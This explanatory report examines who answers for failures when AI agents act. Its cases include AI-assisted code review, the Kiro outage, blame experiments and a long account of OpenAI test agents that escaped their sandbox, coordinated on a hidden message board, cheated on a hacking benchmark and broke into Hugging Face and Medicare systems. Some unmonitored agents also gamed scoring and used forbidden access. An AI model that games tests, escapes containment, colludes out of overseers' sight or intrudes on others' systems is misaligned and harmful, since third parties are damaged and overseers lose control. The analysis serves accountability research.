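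Some of that growth had other causes. By comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers' output in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

The total number of pull requests tripled, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
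|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly.

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, but the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer commented on roughly as many as before. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. This is close to what Romanchuk and Bondar would expect if H hardly changes as G grows.

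But comments are a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer can study a change carefully and approve it without comment, or object to a variable's name without understanding the rest of the code. Even before the CTO set the target, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. They also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-labelled changes than on others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so they don't seem to have approved code without scrutiny just because it came from AI.

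The revert rate is better evidence about quality than about understanding. A revert means somebody noticed a fault and undid the change, so the rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but that no one will be able to modify safely in two years. He and his colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them, and found no sign of it. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage.

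Even a perfect record would not refute Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, because software can work well without anyone at the company understanding it. But it would make the responsibility vacuum matter less, since people mostly look for someone to hold responsible after something goes wrong.

### How much the model proves

Romanchuk and Bondar say their argument does not depend on the value of τ, because for any fixed H some G is too large. That is true, but a company can't use it to determine whether its own G is too large. In He and colleagues' study, the load on each reviewer doubled. If τ at that company is 1.5, its reviews may have become a ritual, but if τ is 10, they are far from that point. Romanchuk and Bondar also decline to say how to measure meaningful verification, so nobody can use their model to determine which is the case.

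Romanchuk and Bondar also treat understanding as all or nothing. The approver with 60 changes could read 12 properly and tell her manager that she hasn't read the other 48. If she picks the 12 that affect payments and passwords, she protects users much better than by glancing at all 60. The vacuum then covers the 48 changes she left unread because they are less dangerous. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this possibility by assuming that every change needs its own approval and that the company puts speed first, but the company could choose differently on both.

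The share of pull requests with a human comment fell by about half in He and colleagues' data, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse. But that is an average, and some reviewers may have stopped reading altogether while others carried on as before.

Under the definition, E also has capacity only if E understands the decision well enough to warrant responsibility for it, so anyone who understands too little is, by definition, not responsible. That lets the approver off too lightly. Like the benefits official, she deserves some of the blame if she quietly approves changes she knows she hasn't read. The company's legal liability to its customers doesn't depend on her understanding either.

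Their definition applies to any decision, including a manager's decision about how fast to work. The CTO in He and colleagues' study had the authority to set the target. Anyone could foresee, without reading code, that doubling each engineer's output without adding enough reviewers to match would leave less time for each review. The CTO therefore had both authority and capacity for that decision, and there was no vacuum. Thompson's argument about responsibility for an organisation's design applies here, and it seems stronger than in most of his examples because one executive announced the target by e-mail.

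Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the CTO still isn't responsible for any particular faulty change, because the CTO never saw it. If a change that nobody read deleted a customer's records, the CTO could fairly say that the company had good AI reviewers and a steady revert rate. That defence might be convincing, but a customer or a court could examine it, and the CTO would have to explain why the target counted merged changes and not reviews.

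### Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and uses. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a system that customers were using in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The details of what Kiro did rest on the word of the Financial Times's sources, four unnamed people at Amazon.

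Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also rejected the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission before it acts unless users configure it otherwise, but that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

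Both accounts could be largely true. As Amazon says, anyone with those permissions could have caused the same damage with an ordinary tool. But an engineer using one would have to choose to delete a live system, and most would hesitate. Excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent because it may use them in ways the engineer doesn't expect.

"User error" is also hard to reconcile with "broader permissions than expected". Someone at Amazon gave the role those permissions, and the engineer may not have known how broad they were. If so, Amazon is blaming the person nearest the failure, as Elish would predict, although its statements don't name anyone.

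The outage is a poor example of a responsibility vacuum. Nothing suggests that an approver had too many changes to understand. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage, so it seems that no second person had to approve this change. Mandatory review is a sensible fix if such changes are rare, but if agents make them by the thousand, it will put more reviewers in the position that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer.

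A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

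The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. Such a rule would give each change a more experienced reviewer, but fewer people would review these changes, so each reviewer would have a higher G.

### Making someone own the batch

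Romanchuk and Bondar think a company has three options. It can limit its agents to as many changes as its reviewers can understand, and give up much of the speed it bought the agents for. It can let the system release changes by itself and accept that the company as a whole is liable for them. Or it can make named people responsible for the results of a batch of changes or an entire system, instead of for each change.

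They say little about how this last option would work, beyond warning that it needs new roles and that the company must accept some overall level of risk. The owner of a payment system, for example, might decide which changes can be released unread and what failure rate would make her stop the agents. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and track the code that people no longer read. These measures would suit the payment system's owner. Under the Market Access Rule, brokers similarly set limits on trading without approving each order.

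This kind of ownership changes what a person has to understand. The owner can't follow every change, but she can know what the tests cover, how often they have missed problems, and how much damage one bad change could do. If something fails, she can explain why she thought the checks were good enough, which someone who approves 60 changes a day can't do.

She also needs the power to slow the agents down. If she answers for every failure but a CTO sets the output target, she is only a more senior moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

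Romanchuk and Bondar name no company that has adopted batch ownership. Sumner came close with Bun. He took charge of a million lines as one decision and published an account of what broke, but Bun was a single project and he had built the original. The company in He and colleagues' study moved towards the automatic option late in the study, when it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. By April 2026, nearly a third of its pull requests got no human review. When one of those goes wrong, there may be no approver to question, but someone decided which changes could skip human review.

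## Experiments and interviews on blame

Researchers have studied how responsible people feel for a failure and how much others blame them for it, mostly with volunteers recruited online. For example, a programmer might approve a faulty change because she had only four minutes to review it. She may feel barely responsible, or she may feel fully responsible even though she had little chance of catching the fault. Her colleagues and customers may blame her more or less than she blames herself.

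### How responsible an overseer feels

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying itself. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, which left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

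In each of the first nine rounds, one of the actions would save the drone, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action felt much less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference.

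Faas and colleagues report a test statistic, H, but no standardised effect sizes. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives the share of variation in the ranked answers associated with group. For people's own responsibility, this is 98.87/273, or 36%, a large effect. For the system's responsibility, it is only 4%. According to the abstract, judgments about the AI did not change between groups, but the results include a significant difference between one option and six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly, so the one-option group did not clearly assign the responsibility they disowned to anyone else.

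This creates a dilemma for anyone designing oversight, because an institution may put a person in charge of a drone both to prevent crashes and to have someone who is genuinely responsible for them. When the AI in the experiment left the overseer only one option, decisions were faster and more accurate, but the overseer felt less responsible. Leaving two options preserved the sense of responsibility but did not make decisions more accurate than leaving six. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether human oversight should be required when the safest design leaves the human with nothing to decide. But the gain in accuracy was built into the experiment, because the AI never ruled out the right answer. With a less accurate AI, leaving one option could produce worse decisions than leaving six.

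In the last round, nobody in any group could have prevented the crash, because neither choosing an action nor rejecting them all would have saved the drone. The people with several options felt responsible anyway, presumably because they thought a different choice might have worked. Their sense of responsibility reflected apparent control, and the one-option group's was more accurate. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". An employer could add a useless second button and get an overseer who accepts the blame, which would be an easy way to build what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

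The participants were not drone experts, and no real drone crashed. They earned £6.32 for about 40 minutes, according to *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment. The one-option group also found the task less meaningful, and this effect grew over the ten rounds. A professional might lose more interest over months of such work, but might also feel much more responsible after a crash that hurt someone.

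### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

What people say about their responsibility may not match how they behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured behaviour by giving people a chance to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

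In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- *Rules*: they specified what to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- *Training data*: they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- *A goal*: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

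| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a program following rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on examples | About 50% |
| By a program given a goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who gives a machine explicit rules has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. An executive who sets a target for output without saying which checks to skip is in a similar position.

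The percentages probably exaggerate the difference between the interfaces. The dial had one honest position and six dishonest ones, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues got similar results after changing the labels at the ends of the dial, but it still had six dishonest positions. They also found the same pattern when they compared the reported rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. At most 25 cents was at stake, so the study can't show what people would do for a promotion or under threat of prosecution. It also can't show that participants felt less responsible. The researchers asked about moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

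A further experiment suggests that vague instructions affect cheating more than the use of a machine does. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a similar experiment about paying tax, however, people asked for slightly more cheating from the AI, telling it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human.

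Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and explicit prohibitions made the tested models comply less often. Still, an institution that replaces a subordinate with a machine may lose someone who would have refused a dishonest order, and it also loses someone who would share the blame for obeying it.

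### How outsiders divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers short stories in which a person and an AI were involved in hacking bank accounts. The volunteers rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
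|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only the person or only the AI chose to hack, participants mostly blamed whichever one did. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. Even when the AI chose both the goal and the method, participants still gave the user about half the maximum blame.

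The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both cases, so, like Thompson, they did not accept avoidable ignorance as an excuse. They blamed the user less than in the earlier experiment, but the AI about as much.

In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the problem of many hands, and the additional hands were a machine's. But the two scores come from people recruited for different experiments, whose average ages were about 38 and 45, so the description of the AI may not explain the whole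 drop.

Studies differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, but in its own experiments participants never blamed property more than its owner. Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally, and another study, set on a farm, in which people blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision.

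Some of this conflict arises because studies address different questions. Some compare the blame people assign to a self-driving car and to a human driver in separate accidents, while others examine how people divide blame between a car and a driver who shared control. In an experiment of the second kind by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed the car less than the driver when both had made mistakes.

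Averages can also hide disagreement between participants. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants rated a company's responsibility at 70 out of 100 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43. But the ratings of the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 49 partly reflects disagreement over whether a machine can be responsible at all. Participants with more experience of AI tended to hold the AI less responsible.

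### Where the machine's share goes

Courts can't make an AI pay, so any fault that a juror would assign to it has to go to someone else or be left out. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 American mock jurors who, unlike those in the radiology experiments, could assign fault to the AI itself. Each juror judged two stories, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice or an AI system that deleted a company's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. Just over a third assigned the AI some fault in at least one story.

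The researchers then told participants that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, and now assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Many American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. In those states, this participant's change would have cut the victim's compensation for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000.

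How often deployers benefit when jurors can't blame the AI depends on where the AI's share of the blame should go. If all of it should go to the deployer, deployers benefited in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, because some of that share went to the victim or the user. But this figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Allowing for that lowers it to 27%, or about 7% of all the judgments in the study, so the benefit was fairly uncommon.

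Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect from the deployer if the user had no money. This would not restore the compensation victims lose because jurors assign them more of the fault.

On the whole, the experiments with outsiders support the view that responsibility moves. Participants who blamed an AI usually still blamed people too. But the mock-juror experiment can't show responsibility disappearing, because the shares had to add up to 100%. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so total blame could fall. In one comparison, participants blamed the user much less but still put a lot of blame on the machine's parts. For a victim, blame that goes to a machine is almost as bad as no blame at all. The drone experiment is better evidence that responsibility can shrink without moving, but it measured only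 overseers' feelings, which did not determine their duties.

All these outsiders judged invented cases in which the researchers had already established who did what, which real investigators may need months to do. The questions in such studies can also resemble the stories too closely. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of an invented legal decision, acknowledges a close resemblance in its questions about control, so the answers may show only that participants understood what they had just read.

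### When experts say accountability fails

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, which they had conducted for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one, and seven a combined social and technical one. From the interviews and 15 published papers, the researchers identified nine conditions under which they think nobody can be held accountable.

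| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, companies and AI agents |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the party at the centre of the claim |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people they cover don't know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain a result or trace its source |
| Moral incapacity | The party blamed can't understand or feel the consequences |
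| Temporal rationalization | Systems work or change too fast for oversight to keep up |
| Accountability displacement | People pass the blame to others or defer to the machine |
| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit take priority over accountability |

Temporal rationalization is the condition most directly about speed and volume. One part of it, "synchronic overload", occurs when a system's decisions are too many, too fast or too complex for people to oversee at the time. The benefits official and the programmer with four minutes per change both face this. The other part, "diachronic erosion", happens gradually as developers leave and models change, until nobody remembers how the system was supposed to work. Volume also matters in actor network dynamics, because agents can start other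 agents faster than anyone can trace who is responsible for them.

The researchers assigned only six interview passages to overload, compared with 38 to unclear rules and 20 to practitioners who did not know or use the existing standards. They caution that these counts don't measure how common each problem is, and they had not designed the interviews to ask about all nine conditions. Interviews can show what professionals worry about, but not how often accountability fails.

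Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues also tested their framework on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him before anyone could have intervened. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

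The researchers found 17 of their 20 warning signs in this case. But three of the 17 were that the AI was not a legal person, lacked the characteristics of a natural person and could not understand consequences. Any current AI system would presumably show all three, even a driverless car whose manufacturer had accepted full legal responsibility for it. A high count is therefore weak evidence that nobody can be held accountable.

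Their central claim is that under some arrangements, no amount of effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement stays the same. They accept that people could resolve most of the conditions by changing the arrangement, but they think no reform can make the machine itself answer for its actions. Overload is much easier to change, since the benefits agency could end it by cutting the official's quota. The OpenClaw agent had a human operator the whole time, and the maintainer could have learned who it was if a rule had required people to register their agents.

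## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. Like the matplotlib maintainer, the company could not tell whose agents they were. Weil writes in an opinion article, *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, that its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

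OpenAI had built the models, was running them and had the authority to stop them, so it was developer, deployer and overseer at once. The agents acted faster than the company and reached systems that nobody there was watching.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. To see the models' full ability, staff made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the safeguards that customers' versions have, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement. Each agent was supposed to work without open internet access or contact with the other agents.

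The trouble came mostly from tasks the agents could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Some left their test environment, set up a message board, and looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages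 and files in about 125 hours. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed 194 hours to read them all.

OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

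The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems, but intruders with that much access could have done much more damage.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In a talk at a security conference, OpenAI said it found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

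| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brings down an internal service, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, tests are under way again, and agents set up a new message board |
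| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

One team saw the warning signs in May, and a different group handled the incident in July. When the security staff rebuilt the damaged service, they wiped the agents' first message board without knowing what it was. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The people with the power to keep the tests stopped therefore lacked knowledge that others in the company had, which is an example of the problem of many hands within a single company.

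OpenAI didn't need anyone to read 70,000 messages, because it already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI used this software on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had a capacity for oversight that it left unused. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had time to improve the monitor after July, so the earlier version might not have worked as well.

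Almost everything the public knows about the May warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had set, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents in training. The researchers could establish what the agents did, but a court would also want to know what the staff knew, and so far most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

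OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules resemble Thompson's proposal to put particular people in charge of an organisation's defects. OpenAI's published account does not name anyone who held such a role in July.

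### Medicare and the contractor Irregular

Agents from OpenAI had also reached Australian government systems in June, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

From June to August, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, and whether it should have known depends on how closely a careful company would have watched them. After that it did know, so the agents' autonomy does not explain the delay in reporting to Canberra. OpenAI may have needed time to check what had happened, but a government can't secure a system or warn the people whose data it holds until someone tells it about the intrusion.

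After OpenAI's announcement, other companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed similar cases of unauthorised access during security tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. An outside contractor, Irregular, had run the tests for Google and Meta.

Such an arrangement gives a developer and a contractor separate roles that OpenAI had combined. The developer probably knows most about how its model behaves, while the contractor knows most about the test environment. If the contractor leaves a route to the internet open, it has made the more obvious mistake. But a developer that hands over a model trained to be persistent, and asks for a test without the usual safeguards, can foresee what may happen if the model can reach the internet. Each is partly to blame, whatever the other did wrong.

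American law is less even-handed, because a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence unless the work is inherently dangerous. To hold the developer liable, a victim of one of these tests would have to show that the developer itself was careless or persuade a court that testing a hacking AI is inherently dangerous work, like demolition.

### What reasonable care would have been

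Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's announcement, thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had acted unreasonably in weakening the models' safeguards, but he was not confident that it would succeed. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way, had put them in an isolated environment, and had a good reason to find out what a less restricted model could do.

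The reports that came out in August give a plaintiff better arguments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A plaintiff no longer has to object to the test itself, only to OpenAI resuming it in July without monitoring, when agents had reached the internet in May and had just brought down an internal service. OpenAI's position looks uncomfortably similar to that of Knight Capital, whose staff ignored 97 e-mails, and Uber, which had already caught 18 distracted drivers.

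This was not the first escape, and after May OpenAI had reason to expect another, even if it could not have guessed the route. The company could answer that it had tested its environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, but this would be a good answer only for a first escape.

It is harder to decide what standard of care should apply. Courts often ask what other careful companies do, but very few companies run such tests, and several of those had break-ins of their own. When California later sued, OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Common practice in an industry is relevant evidence, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. A better guide may be OpenAI's own practice of monitoring its agents when they wrote ordinary code. It is hard to see why agents with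 instructions to hack and reduced safeguards needed less supervision.

A plaintiff would face two further obstacles. American rules of evidence generally prevent anyone from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so OpenAI's new monitoring rules would not count against it. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and Hugging Face probably lost mostly staff time.

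### Whose intent, whose employee, whose product?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in or known about it at the time.

The agents' records would be damning if a person had written them. In its chain of thought, one agent described using a leaked credential to attack Hugging Face and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, while a few refused. But a court would have to accept that a machine's written reasoning can amount to intent and then attribute that intent to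 the company. Weil thinks the Act was written with human beings in mind and does not cover this.

Vicarious liability does not apply because an AI system is neither a legal person nor an employee, the same reason the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave in Britain. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay damages, however carefully it had hired and trained that person.

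Weil considers what would happen if the law did treat AI systems as having legal duties. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil concludes that OpenAI would be liable, as the nightclub is for the rough bouncer, because the agents were trying to get a high score on the test OpenAI had set them.

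Evidence published after his article makes the comparison less clear. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own task to run experiments for the others. Those agents look more like the bouncer who left his post. This exposes a weakness in extending vicarious liability to machines, because a developer could owe less the further its system strayed from its instructions.

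Product liability would not depend on whether anyone was careless, and Florida is already testing whether it covers AI. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it unusual to treat a chatbot as a product in this way.

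Even if Florida wins, Hugging Face would gain little. Product liability law protects bystanders, but it covers only products that a business sells or supplies to others. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and nobody had bought the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part.

### What AB 316 rules out

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

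The law removes one defence but creates no new claim. A plaintiff must still prove everything the claim normally requires. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

OpenAI therefore can't argue in a California court that it owes nothing because its agents acted on their own, though it can argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen that they would attack Hugging Face. The two defenses rest on much the same facts. AB 316 in effect rules out Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, but lets a defendant argue his main premise, that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

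This makes AB 316 less powerful than it sounds, but still useful. Without it, a company might persuade a judge that an agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as another person's deliberate crime sometimes does. The case could then end before anyone examined how the company had supervised the agent. Under AB 316, the two sides have to argue about that supervision.

### The lawsuits

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but it has shown no sign of suing. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models. Others have sued under laws that do not require the plaintiff to be the company the agents attacked.

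Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's anti-hacking law. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". To show that it was harmed, LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the incident.

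Willful blindness normally means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who switched off the monitors to avoid learning what the agents were doing would fit that definition, but OpenAI's account is closer to that of a manager who never thought to switch them on. To show willful blindness, LASST would need internal messages that contradict that account, which it may be able to demand if the case goes ahead.

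LASST wants a court order rather than damages. Among other things, the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. By OpenAI's account, no one there knew about the break-in until a week after it had ended, so a ban on knowing access might not have prevented it. An order requiring monitoring during every such test would do more. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

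California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents.

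IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. Still, after so many incidents, OpenAI can hardly call another one unforeseeable.

Bonta's two claims avoid most of the obstacles Hugging Face would face. He first claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. A court can judge those statements without deciding what an agent intended. His second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. California argues that the danger from unsafe tests outweighs their value to society. Courts have traditionally applied public nuisance law to problems like polluted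 rivers and blocked roads, and they may hesitate to extend it.

The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every agent that attacked Hugging Face, the penalty for that incident would be about $1.75 million. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is also seeking an order to change how OpenAI tests models and the surrender of any profits it made from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These are more serious threats to the company than the penalties.

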